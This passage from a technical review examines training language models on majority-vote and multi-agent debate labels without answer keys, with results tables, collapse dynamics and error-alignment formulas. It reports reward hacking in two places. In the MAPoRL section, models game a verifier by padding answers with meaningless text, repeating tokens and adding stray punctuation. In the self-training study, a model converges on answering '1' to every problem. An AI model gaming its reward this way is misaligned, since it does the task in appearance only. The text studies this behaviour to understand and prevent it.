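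The researchers checked the answers to 742 problems and found that majority solutions were right 68.0% of the time and minority solutions 28.1% of the time. Whenever a minority solution is right, the majority is wrong, so more than a quarter of the minority solutions produced preference pairs in which the wrong solution was labeled as better. Ranking solutions by the probability the model assigned to them was less accurate, with 51.5% of high-ranked and 33.2% of low-ranked solutions correct.

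### Voting without discussion as a special case

With R = 1, the copies never read one another's work, so MACA reduces to voting among independent samples. The GRPO version then becomes the method of *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), which trains a model on the unlabelled questions it has to answer and rewards each response that matches the most common answer.

The DPO version becomes very similar to *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), or ScPO, which prefers a response with the most common answer to one with the least common answer, provided the winner has enough votes. For the answers 12, 12 and 15, both methods prefer a 12 to the 15. They differ when there are more than two distinct answers. If eight samples give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, ScPO prefers a 12 to the 9 and doesn't use the 15s, while MACA prefers each of the five 12s to each of the other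 three responses, which makes 15 pairs. ScPO's vote threshold also excludes the random winners that MACA can produce.

All these methods reduce the votes to a single label. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this for discarding every minority solution regardless of quality. The label also doesn't record the margin of the vote. A solution that lost by five votes to four gets the same reward of 0 as one that lost by eight to one, although the closer vote is much weaker evidence that the solution is wrong.

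### Results with small models

Samanta and colleagues trained four models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three copies debated for two rounds, and no response could exceed 256 tokens. Each model trained separately on 1,500 questions from each of three collections: MATH, the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and the multiple-choice problems of MathQA. The table gives the accuracy of the vote after debate, on 500 new questions from the same collection:

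| Model | Questions | Before training | After training | Best objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | MATH | 32.4% | 46.5% | KTO |
| Qwen-2B | GSM8K | 49.6% | 63.1% | KTO |
| Qwen-2B | MathQA | 24.2% | 32.6% | KTO |
| Llama-3B | MATH | 37.8% | 52.9% | KTO |
| Llama-3B | GSM8K | 65.6% | 73.1% | KTO |
| Llama-3B | MathQA | 21.6% | 64.0% | KTO |
| Phi-4B | MATH | 44.4% | 49.9% | GRPO |
| Phi-4B | GSM8K | 79.6% | 84.7% | DPO |
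| Phi-4B | MathQA | 49.6% | 63.1% | GRPO |
| Llama-8B | MATH | 32.8% | 59.7% | DPO |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 74.0% | 81.9% | DPO |
| Llama-8B | MathQA | 44.6% | 69.3% | DPO |

KTO did best with the two smaller models and DPO with the largest. Imitation was never best, and in five of the twelve cases it made the model worse. When a single copy answered alone, DPO was best in seven cases, KTO in three and GRPO in two. Llama-8B's solo accuracy on MATH doubled from 22.9% to 46.0%, so training improved the individual model as well as the group.

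Training also made discussion more useful. Before training, the average copy of Llama-8B was right on 22.9% of MATH problems in the first round and 22.5% in the second. After one cycle of training, the figures were 44.5% and 55.7%. Including the other copies' solutions in the training prompts seems to have helped, since the final vote was more accurate with them in six of eight comparisons that used DPO.

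Agreement rose more than the accuracy of the vote. On GSM8K, the share of Qwen-2B's debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4% after training with DPO, while the vote's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 58.5%. Part of the increase in unanimity came from a drop in responses without a readable answer, from 13.8% to 0.6%, since a copy that gives no answer can't match the others.

### Comparisons with true labels and simple votes

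The researchers repeated the training with true labels, taken from an answer key. This gives 24 comparisons of accuracy after debate, covering the four models, the MATH and GSM8K datasets, and the three objectives other than imitation. True labels gave higher accuracy in twelve comparisons and majority labels in the other twelve. With DPO, for example, Llama-8B reached 61.8% on MATH with true labels and 60.8% with majority labels.

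Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence that debate can replace an answer key. But some runs with true labels went badly for reasons unrelated to the labels. KTO with true labels cut Llama-3B's accuracy on MATH from 37.8% to 15.8%, and correct labels should not do that unless the training is unstable. The tie is also surprising if the models mainly learned correctness, given how many dissenting solutions were right. A simpler explanation is that the models learned something else from both kinds of label, such as finishing within 256 tokens. A response that breaks off before its answer matches neither the key nor the majority, so both kinds of label mark it wrong.

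The researchers also trained models on votes from a single round, taken before any discussion. They used GRPO, as in *TTRL*, and DPO, as in ScPO but without its weighted loss. They then tested single copies of the trained models. DPO on debate labels beat single-round DPO in all eight pairings of model and question set, and beat single-round GRPO in six. On MATH, Llama-8B rose from 36.0% to 39.7% with single-round DPO, to 43.5% with single-round GRPO, and to 53.1% with DPO on debate labels.

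This doesn't prove that the debate's majority was a more accurate label, because the solutions changed too. In the debate condition, DPO trained on solutions that the copies wrote after reading each other's, and those can be much better even when the label is the same. Before training, Qwen-2B's average accuracy on MATH rose from 7.7% in the first round to 21.5% in the second, probably because a copy that has seen a finished solution needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. Debate training also took more computation, at 0.73 to 1.68 GPU hours compared with 0.075 to 0.58 for single-round DPO. A fairer test would match debate's computation by drawing more independent samples, and would change the label while keeping the solutions fixed.

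MACA makes its labels without using the correct answers. A little information about those answers may still have influenced training through the learning rate, which the researchers chose by comparing performance, presumably against an answer key.

### Learning to finish the answer

The 256-token limit was severe. It cut off 82.8% of the untrained Qwen-2B's responses on MATH. To see how much it mattered, Samanta and colleagues tested models that had trained under the limit with up to 2,048 tokens, which was enough for every response to finish:

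| Model and questions | 256 tokens, before training | 256 tokens, after | 2,048 tokens, before training | 2,048 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6% | 26.8% | 38.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 60.8% |

With the longer limit, the trained models still scored 6 to 22 percentage points higher than the untrained ones, so training did more than teach them to be brief. But on GSM8K and MathQA, raising the limit helped the untrained models about as much as training did, and on MATH it helped far more. In a separate test with 512 tokens, Llama-3B gained 6.4 points on MATH, compared with 21.2 at 256 tokens, and its 10.8-point gain on GSM8K disappeared.

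The researchers attribute 69% to 100% of the improvement to better reasoning, based on an estimate of what the truncated responses would have scored if they had finished. For Qwen-2B on MATH, they estimate that finishing would have added nothing. Their test contradicts this, since the same untrained model scored 10.4% with 256 tokens and 32.8% with 512.

Training can also raise a model's score by teaching it the answer format. The program that reads the answers accepts only those in a specified box, so a response that ends with "The answer is A" is marked wrong even if A is correct. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, the untrained Qwen-2B scored 3.8%, although guessing among five options would give 20%. Training on mathematics raised this to 63.4%. With a more lenient program that also accepted answers in ordinary sentences, the improvement was 21.4 points instead of 59.6.

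On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-2B's score rose from 0.4% to 16.7%, and from 12.5% to 23.7% with 512 tokens. Both final scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model became more likely to produce an answer that the program could read, but the improvement probably has little to do with knowing more science.

Majority labels are well suited to teaching a model to finish and format its answers, which is useful, but a developer could teach this more directly by rewarding complete, readable responses. The evidence that majority labels improve reasoning is strongest for Qwen-2B on GSM8K, where most of the gain remained under the longer limit. But the published tests don't combine that limit with the lenient program, so even there they can't separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting.

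### Debate traces for a single model

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, also train on the outcome of a consensus debate, but they first try to improve the debate. They noticed that copies of the model often dropped a correct answer for a confident wrong one, so they prompt each copy to say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in each of two other solutions, and change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning. With three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate of adopting a wrong answer without new reasoning fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

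The debate stops when all the copies agree or after five rounds, when a majority vote decides. The researchers then train one model with GRPO and the reward

reward = 2 × 1[answer = consensus] + 0.5 × 1[correct format] + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

where the length is in tokens. A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the consensus and 0.68 if it doesn't. Unlike MACA's reward, this one states openly that format and brevity count, but agreement still matters most.

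After one cycle, the six tested models had gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. Each trained model, answering alone, also beat a debate among three copies of its untrained version. GRPO did better than DPO here, whereas DPO usually did better with MACA. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 68.6% to 74.7% with GRPO and to 69.9% with DPO, but fell to 67.9% with imitation. The two teams used different models, prompts and rewards, so neither result establishes which objective works best with majority labels.

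Srivastava and colleagues also compared training on all questions with training only on those where the copies had disagreed at first. Using all of them was better by 4.4 points on average. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but the result also suggests that questions with immediate agreement are worth keeping, though DPO on majority and minority pairs can't use them. A second training cycle added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

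The researchers say their method uses no ground truth, and the formula above contains only the consensus answer. But their implementation notes list "an answer correctness reward" without defining correctness. They probably mean a match with the consensus. If they mean a match with the answer key, the reward used ground truth directly, and the results provide little evidence about majority labels.

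### Copies that specialise

MACA pools the solutions of all the copies for DPO. *Multiagent finetuning* (2025) instead gives each copy its own training data from the discussions, so that copies of one base model diverge. This is meant to preserve varied reasoning, which lets the group keep improving for more cycles than a single model trained on its own output. Variety could also make the majority label more reliable if it reduces shared mistakes.

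Samanta and colleagues treat their imitation objective as the equivalent of this approach, and it did worse than the objectives that also use dissenting solutions. Their comparison tests only the imitation of majority solutions. It ran for a single cycle, so it could not show whether specialised copies last longer. This approach, too, selects solutions by majority agreement without checking them for correctness, so different copies can still learn the same wrong answer if they all start with it.

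### A verifier that has seen the answers

*MAPoRL* (2025) trains models to discuss, but the reward comes from a *verifier*, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. In one version of the reward, a copy earns credit for its own answer and for its effect on later ones:

reward = (own score now + sum over later turns of γ^k × mean score of all copies) / (sum of γ^k over the current and later turns)

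Here k is the number of turns after the current one, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. Suppose two copies have one turn left and γ is 1. If a copy's answer scores 0.2 now and its group averages 0.8 on the next turn, the copy earns (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5. A poor answer can therefore earn a reasonable reward if it leads to better ones. Copies aren't rewarded just for agreeing, since two that settle on the same wrong answer both score low if the verifier recognises the error.

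For mathematics, the researchers had a model generate up to 100 solutions to each of 7,463 GSM8K questions, then used the answer key to mark them right or wrong. The verifier trained on these marked solutions and classified 91% of solutions correctly. The policy then trained on other questions, for which the reward needed no answer key. When the answers are 12, 12 and 15, such a verifier could favour 15, whereas a majority label always favours 12.

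After training on logical-inference questions, three copies of a small Phi-3 model improved from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns on GSM8K, while untrained copies fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. In another test, trained models answering alone on GSM8K did no better than before (60.4% and 61.1%, compared with 60.9%), so they had learned how to use the discussion. But the published prompts show each copy the verifier's score for every earlier answer. A copy could improve simply by following the highest score, and it would then need a verifier whenever it answers questions.

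The models also exploited weaknesses in the verifier. Some gave very short answers and, after the researchers set a minimum length, sometimes padded them with meaningless text. Others repeated tokens or added punctuation after the final answer. The researchers penalized each trick and added a separate check that a response contained real reasoning.

*MAPoRL* also tested two bonuses aimed at conformity. The first applied when the majority was right. It rewarded a copy for moving to the right answer and penalised it for leaving that answer. With this bonus, the share of answers that went from right to wrong despite a correct majority fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. The second bonus also rewarded moving to the right answer and penalised leaving it, but applied when the majority was wrong. *MAPoRL* reports a small benefit from the second bonus, but the published frequencies show none. Copies abandoned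 a right answer in the presence of a wrong majority in 5.6% of cases, both with and without the bonus.

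## What repeated training on majority answers does to a model

The experiments with debate labels ran for only one or two cycles. In longer training, each update changes the model that generates the next round of votes. Training rewards the majority answer, so the model gives that answer more often and it wins the next vote more easily, whether or not it is right. Researchers have studied this loop mainly with a simpler method, voting among independent samples, as in *TTRL*.

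### How a majority entrenches itself

Suppose a model gives only two answers to the gems question, the wrong 560 and the correct 595. At each step it writes three solutions, and those that match the majority earn the reward. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average effect of such an update on the log-odds of 560, up to a constant factor:

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

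Here p is the probability that a single solution ends in 560.

| Solutions that end in 560 | Chance that 560 wins the vote | Average push towards 560 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | −0.048 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.048 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 0.096 |
| 99% | 99.97% | 0.010 |

Repeated training on majority answers makes the initially most common answer even more common, quickly at first and then more slowly as solutions with other answers become rare. If 60% of a model's solutions initially give the wrong answer, 560, and 40% give the right one, training gradually moves the model away from the right answer.

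Drawing more samples doesn't help with such a question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the errors of majority labels into two parts. One part comes from the *population majority*, the answer that would win among an unlimited number of samples, which may be wrong. The other is sampling noise, since a limited number of samples can produce a different winner by chance. For a question with two possible answers and an odd number of samples m, the probability that this happens is at most

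exp(−2mγ²)

where γ is the distance between the model's chance of a correct answer and one half.

If the model is right on 30% of attempts, γ is 0.2. With 33 samples, the bound is exp(−2.64), or about 0.07. The population majority is wrong here, so the label is right only when the sample majority differs from it by chance. The bound implies that the label is wrong at least 93% of the time, and the exact figure is 99.2%. The label would be wrong 70% of the time with one sample, 78% with three and 92% with eleven. Extra samples make the label more likely to match the answer the model already prefers, which helps only if that answer is right.

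A correct answer that appears 30% of the time can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered over many values. But the votes can't be used to tell whether this has happened because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a decisive wrong majority looks exactly like a decisive right one. Their own training method addresses only the sampling noise.

The majority answer is wrong more often on hard questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without further training. The majority was wrong on about 25% of the 500 problems in a standard test set. It was wrong on 66 of the 134 problems at the highest difficulty level (49%), compared with about 17% of the easier problems.

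### When an answer becomes final

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten-option multiple-choice questions and counted a question as settled once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions settled, and none of their answers later changed.

When two options start close together, chance in the first few votes decides which one wins. For a simplified model in which each option has its own parameter, Hwang and colleagues prove that the runner-up's chance of winning is about the probability that a normally distributed noise term exceeds the initial gap. In one of their simulations, the gap was about half a standard deviation of this noise, and the runner-up won 30% of the time. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would halve the noise and lower this to about 15%. Smaller updates therefore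 favour the initial leader, even when it is wrong. For one model, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so early votes that happened to favour the runner-up could have helped on these.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems while three models trained on them repeatedly. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% got worse. With Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the three, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples at first, while the majority answer was still changing from step to step, but only 3.3% once the majority had settled. The collapse came sooner on harder sets of problems.

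Average accuracy can hide such losses. The same Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the 500 problems in one set and learned 0.2% of them, yet its reported accuracy on that set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had almost stopped giving the right answer on more than half the problems, its accuracy could hardly have exceeded 48%, so either many of the losses were small or the accuracy figure comes from an earlier point in training than the problem counts. Stronger models declined less, and Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the problems in this set.

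### One answer for every question

A model could learn to give the same answer to every question, which is worse than settling on a separate wrong answer for each hard one. Every vote would then be unanimous, and every response would earn the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

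Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, using the majority answer from 32 samples as the label for each problem. Accuracy on other test problems at first rose as fast as with true labels, and it peaked at about double its starting level after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward jumped, accuracy fell, and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour. After 1,200 steps it answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by meaningless words. Training with true labels kept improving the model throughout.

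At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model could have trained on the whole collection once. The collapse therefore didn't depend on revisiting the same problems many times. A 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

Shafayat and colleagues also describe three conditions under which training stayed stable:

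- Training on only the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) made the model give one consistent answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the votes soon became unanimous and left nothing more to learn.
- On the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly reached about 0.9 and accuracy held up through three passes over the data.
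- With labels that the original model had produced before training, accuracy was similar to the peak with live votes and didn't collapse.

The last result is the most informative. Many of those labels were wrong majority answers, but training could not change them, so the model could no longer raise its reward by making its votes agree.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 1,024 questions with majority labels, improved for a while. After 500 steps, its reward spiked as it converged on a single output, and its performance dropped. Of the models compared, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved with majority labels.

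In another experiment from the same study, the researchers replaced some true labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept the labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, whereas the performance of Llama models suffered at 50% and above. Fixed labels based on wrong majority answers can thus do less damage than a live vote. The comparison isn't exact, because the remaining labels were guaranteed to be right, and a live vote offers no such guarantee.

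Some runs stall without collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on three sets of test problems and tracked how many samples gave the majority answer. On AIME 2024, this share rose much faster with majority labels than with true ones. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement had reached its maximum. The final accuracies were:

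| Problems, hardest first | Before training | Majority labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

Training on majority labels helped on every problem set, but the gap between those models and models trained on true labels grew from 10 points on the easiest problems to 41 on the hardest. Part of that gap is misleading because the models with true labels trained on the test answers themselves, and with only 30 problems they could have memorised many of them.

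### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The October 2026 study by Wilson and colleagues gives strong evidence that training with majority labels can still work when many labels are wrong, although these failures suggest otherwise. Training sums the effects of many questions into one update of shared parameters, so a wrong label matters mainly if other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

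An update is a direction in the space of the model's parameters. Two updates have a *cosine* of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Wilson and colleagues took a single set of responses from each of five models and calculated two updates from it, one with majority labels and one with the answer key. Most of what a question contributes is specific to that question, so even two answer-key updates from different halves of the questions don't point exactly the same way. The researchers used the agreement between those halves as their benchmark, and estimated the cosine with an unlimited number of questions as

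c = X / √(Y × Z)

where X is the cosine between a majority update on one half and an answer-key update on the other, Y is the cosine between two answer-key updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority updates.

| Model | Two answer-key updates (Y) | Majority and answer key (X) | Estimated cosine (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
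| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. In expectation, the two kinds of label move each model in the same direction.

A wrong label does little harm because it barely affects the model's answers even to its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question came from training on that question itself. In Qwen3-4B's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from majority labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch outweighed each question's wrong label.

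The comparison excludes questions for which the answer key gives all 16 responses the same reward, because those questions contribute nothing to the answer-key update. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 92 of the 256 questions. Some of the 92 must be questions the model never solves, where any majority is wrong but can still influence training. The results are therefore less reassuring for very hard questions than for moderately hard ones.

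### The formula for misdirection

Wilson and colleagues divide the effect of wrong labels into *shrinkage*, which only shortens the step in the right direction, and *misdirection*, which turns it sideways. Misdirection is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the answer-key update:

misdirection² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with wrong labels. For a single question, s_e is the typical size of the sideways error and s_g is the typical size of the contribution to the answer-key update. Alignment is the average degree to which contributions from different questions point the same way. The answer-key contributions have alignment ρ_g, and the errors have alignment ρ_e, called their *error coherence*.

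Take a batch of 256 questions with 30% wrong labels. Let errors and correct contributions have equal sizes, and let ρ_g be 0.022, the value measured for Qwen3-4B on questions with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), then

misdirection² = 0.3 / (1 + 255 × 0.022) = 0.3 / 6.61 = 0.045

so misdirection is about 0.21, which turns the update by 12 degrees if there is no shrinkage. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, then

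misdirection² = 0.3 × (1 + 75.8 × 0.045) / 6.61 = 0.20

and misdirection is about 0.45, a turn of 24 degrees. Larger batches widen the difference:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors with alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

As the number of questions grows, the correct signal grows almost in proportion, while unrelated errors add up more slowly, like the steps of a random walk. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so no batch is large enough to remove them.

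In Qwen3-4B before training, the errors from majority labels had an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about as low as that of a random reward. The model's mistakes were specific to individual questions.

### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

To test whether alignment really matters more than the number of errors, the researchers corrupted the answer key in two ways. Random flips reversed the reward of randomly chosen responses. Shared-rule flips reversed about as many rewards, but always those of the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses. All the figures come from the same responses by Qwen3-1.7B:

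| Source of the reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Estimated cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 10% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.036 |
| Shared-rule flips | 10% | 0.773 |
| Shared-rule flips | 20% | 0.287 |
| Shared-rule flips | 31% | −0.129 |

Random flips shorten the average update without changing its direction. If a share ε of rewards is flipped, the update keeps 1 − 2ε of its length, or 40% when ε is 0.3. This fraction equals J, the measure Rad and colleagues use for judges. If the flips follow a shared rule at the same rate, the update points slightly away from the correct direction. This is worse than the example with a misdirection of 0.45 because shared errors can also directly oppose the correct signal, which the misdirection formula doesn't count.

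Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question also fell short. A vote weighted by the model's confidence scored 0.975, a general-purpose reward model scored 0.982, and a reward for length alone scored −0.415. The first two shortfalls are small in a single update, but training repeats the same preference at every step.

### From one update to a whole run

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same questions, once with each kind of label. After 20 steps with majority labels, the model's majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hardest test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. Only 4.4% of the problems with a correct majority answer changed to an incorrect one.

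The run trained on true labels still improved more. When the model answered once, majority labels raised its accuracy by 23.7 percentage points and true labels by 26.2. When it voted over 64 samples, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. Majority labels mostly taught the model to give, on a single attempt, the answer it would already have reached by voting. They corrected far fewer wrong majorities than true labels did. Doubling the batch size didn't clearly close the gap, which is what one would expect if misdirection within each step wasn't the cause.

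The errors at different steps also became slightly related over time. Between steps 3 and 11, their average cosine was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the answer-key updates. If these figures stayed constant, the accumulated error would level off at roughly a tenth of the accumulated signal. That would slow learning without ruining the model, so a collapse would require the errors to become more alike later in training. The study stopped before this could happen, although the model's output became much more random after step 15, and by step 20 fewer responses contained a readable answer.

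### How a shared bias grows

Ding explains how errors that cancel at first could later line up. In this model there are N questions with two possible answers, and half the questions favour one answer while half favour the other. Each question depends on its own parameter and on one shared by all the questions, such as a general preference for a particular answer. At the start, the two halves pull the shared parameter in opposite directions and cancel. Then chance makes one answer slightly more common across all the questions. This tips a few votes, which strengthens the shared preference and so tips more votes.

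The growth stops when the questions have become confident enough, at about 79% with three samples per vote. Each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, so with more questions, each takes longer to settle and the shared preference has more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F* / F])

questions, where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ the strength of the shared parameter, F the push from the earlier formula at the questions' starting confidence, and F* its largest value, 0.096.

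In simulations, collapse began when λ² × N × ln[F* / F] reached about 2.6. With an invented λ of 0.1, training would collapse with about 500 questions if they start at 62% confidence, and with about 4,500 if they start at 73%. At 79% or more, collapse never occurs in this model. These results fit the stability of the easiest third of DAPO. They also fit an experiment by He and colleagues, cited by Ding, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

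A small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, gave more direct evidence. When Ding changed its output layer so that no shared preference could form, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when the shared preference did. The theory is weaker as a forecasting tool. Predictions from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but underestimated collapse, and they were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. A bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced stopped the network from favouring a single answer, but it developed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered.

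Multiple-choice experiments by Hwang and colleagues show that training a full-sized language model on one question can affect its answers to others. When the models trained on questions in sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone. Training on the other questions in the set shifted the model towards particular answer letters, much as the researchers' frozen model had predicted.

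### Shared errors and revisited questions

The conflicting results become easier to reconcile when one compares how many questions each model saw and how often:

| Experiment | Number of questions | Passes over them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | About 29,000 | Less than a fifth of one | Updates match the answer key |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 17,398 | About one by step 1,200 | Same answer to every question |
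| Rahman and colleagues, science | 1,024 | About 31 by step 500 | Convergence on a single output |
| Shafayat and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 30 | Many | Stable, one answer per question |
| Lin and colleagues | 30 to 500 | Many | Wrong answers lock in one by one |

Training on the same questions repeatedly entrenches individual mistakes. A wrong label in a single large batch has almost no effect on the model's answer to that question, but the effect accumulates if the same wrong majority wins on every pass. Small question sets make this worse because each question also makes up a larger share of the update. Using fresh questions avoids the problem. This probably explains why the model trained by Wilson and colleagues corrected wrong majorities on problems it had never trained on, while Lin and colleagues found that wrong majorities became more entrenched on problems that were repeated many times.

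Shared errors cause the wider collapse, which can happen without a second pass through the questions. It only takes enough questions and steps for a common bias to grow. Because the bias starts small and reinforces itself, errors can appear unrelated when measured at step 20 even if the model collapses by step 600. The DAPO run passed its peak before it had used every question once, so fresh questions alone don't prevent this kind of failure.

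Fixed labels interrupt both processes, but Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model delivered far less of the correct update than labels from the current one, even though they were nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss in final accuracy with fixed labels. The two teams used different models and measures, so it is unclear how much a developer loses by fixing the labels.

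### What debate might change

All of these experiments take the majority answer from independent samples, without discussion. None measured error coherence for labels from a debate, so the effect of debate can only be inferred.

Discussion makes the copies' answers depend on one another, which weakens the vote on each question. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a hidden factor influences all the samples for a question, a larger vote converges on the answer that factor favours, which need not be the best answer overall. The proof doesn't mention debate, but an early persuasive solution could act as such a factor. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, 595, on 60% of independent attempts. A large enough vote would almost always choose 595. But if a persuasive wrong solution leads every copy to answer 560 in 40% of debates, the label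 is wrong 40% of the time, however many copies take part.

This concerns dependence within a single question. For training, it matters more whether the resulting mistakes have something in common across questions, and there are arguments on both sides.

Debate could make errors more alike if it rewards the same kind of solution every time. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that confident solutions tend to win discussions. If this happens on question after question, the labels will favour confident solutions, and Wilson and colleagues found that a vote weighted by confidence deviates measurably from the answer key. Discussion may also correct careless slips, which differ from question to question, while leaving misconceptions that all the copies share. The labels would then be more accurate, but the remaining errors would be more closely related.

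By the formula for misdirection, debate could make training worse even if it reduced the number of wrong labels, because the remaining errors could be more aligned. In a batch of 256 questions, 30% wrong labels with unrelated errors give a misdirection of 0.21. If debate cut the wrong labels to 20% but raised the alignment of the errors to 0.045, misdirection would rise to 0.31. With 1,024 questions, it would rise from 0.11 to 0.29. The alignment of 0.045 is an assumption, based on the approximate level that the shared-rule flips produced.

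Debate could also make errors less alike. If a copy can point out a recurring mistake, such as subtracting the 35 twice, discussion would remove the most damaging kind of error. This requires at least one copy to avoid the mistake and the others to recognise that this copy is right. The results on discussion suggest that small models often can't recognise this unless they have trained for it.

The existing debate methods also create their labels in batches before each round of training, so the labels are updated less often than in *TTRL*, which takes a new vote at every step. The stable results after one cycle are therefore weak evidence of what would happen after hundreds of updates with fresh debates.

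## Checks that tie the label to correctness

Collecting more answers doesn't correct a mistake that most copies of a model share. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled models on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Some checks only use the votes more cautiously, while others add evidence, such as the output of a program or a set of known answers.

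### Refusing to label a weak majority

Ordinary voting treats the most common answer as correct however few copies gave it. If a share f of the responses match the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

√((1 − f) / f)

This value is 2 when a fifth of the responses match and 0.5 when four-fifths do. The total over the matching responses is the same in both cases, so a label with 20% support influences the model as strongly as one with 80%.

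Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, withhold the label when support is weak. Their method, Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), has two rules:

- An answer counts as right only if at least 37.5% of the responses give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.
- An answer counts as wrong if fewer than 12.5% of the responses give it and the model's next-word probabilities were at least as spread out as average while it wrote them.

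All other answers stay unlabelled. The second rule relies on bad answers being easier to recognise than good ones. On one set of competition problems, almost every answer that SCRL labelled wrong was wrong.

Qwen2.5-3B trained on the 2025 AIME problems reached 8.4% accuracy with SCRL and 2.6% with ordinary voting. Without the negative labels it reached only 1.2%, so penalising bad answers mattered at least as much as abstaining. On an easier set, removing the abstention rule made almost no difference. A larger mathematics model averaged 49.3% over five sets with SCRL and 41.6% with voting, but most of that gap came from one set of physics-based problems on which ordinary voting broke down during training. Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse with SCRL than with voting on that set. Yan and colleagues suspect that rounding and equivalent formulas split the votes for the right answer, so the method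 abstained too often.

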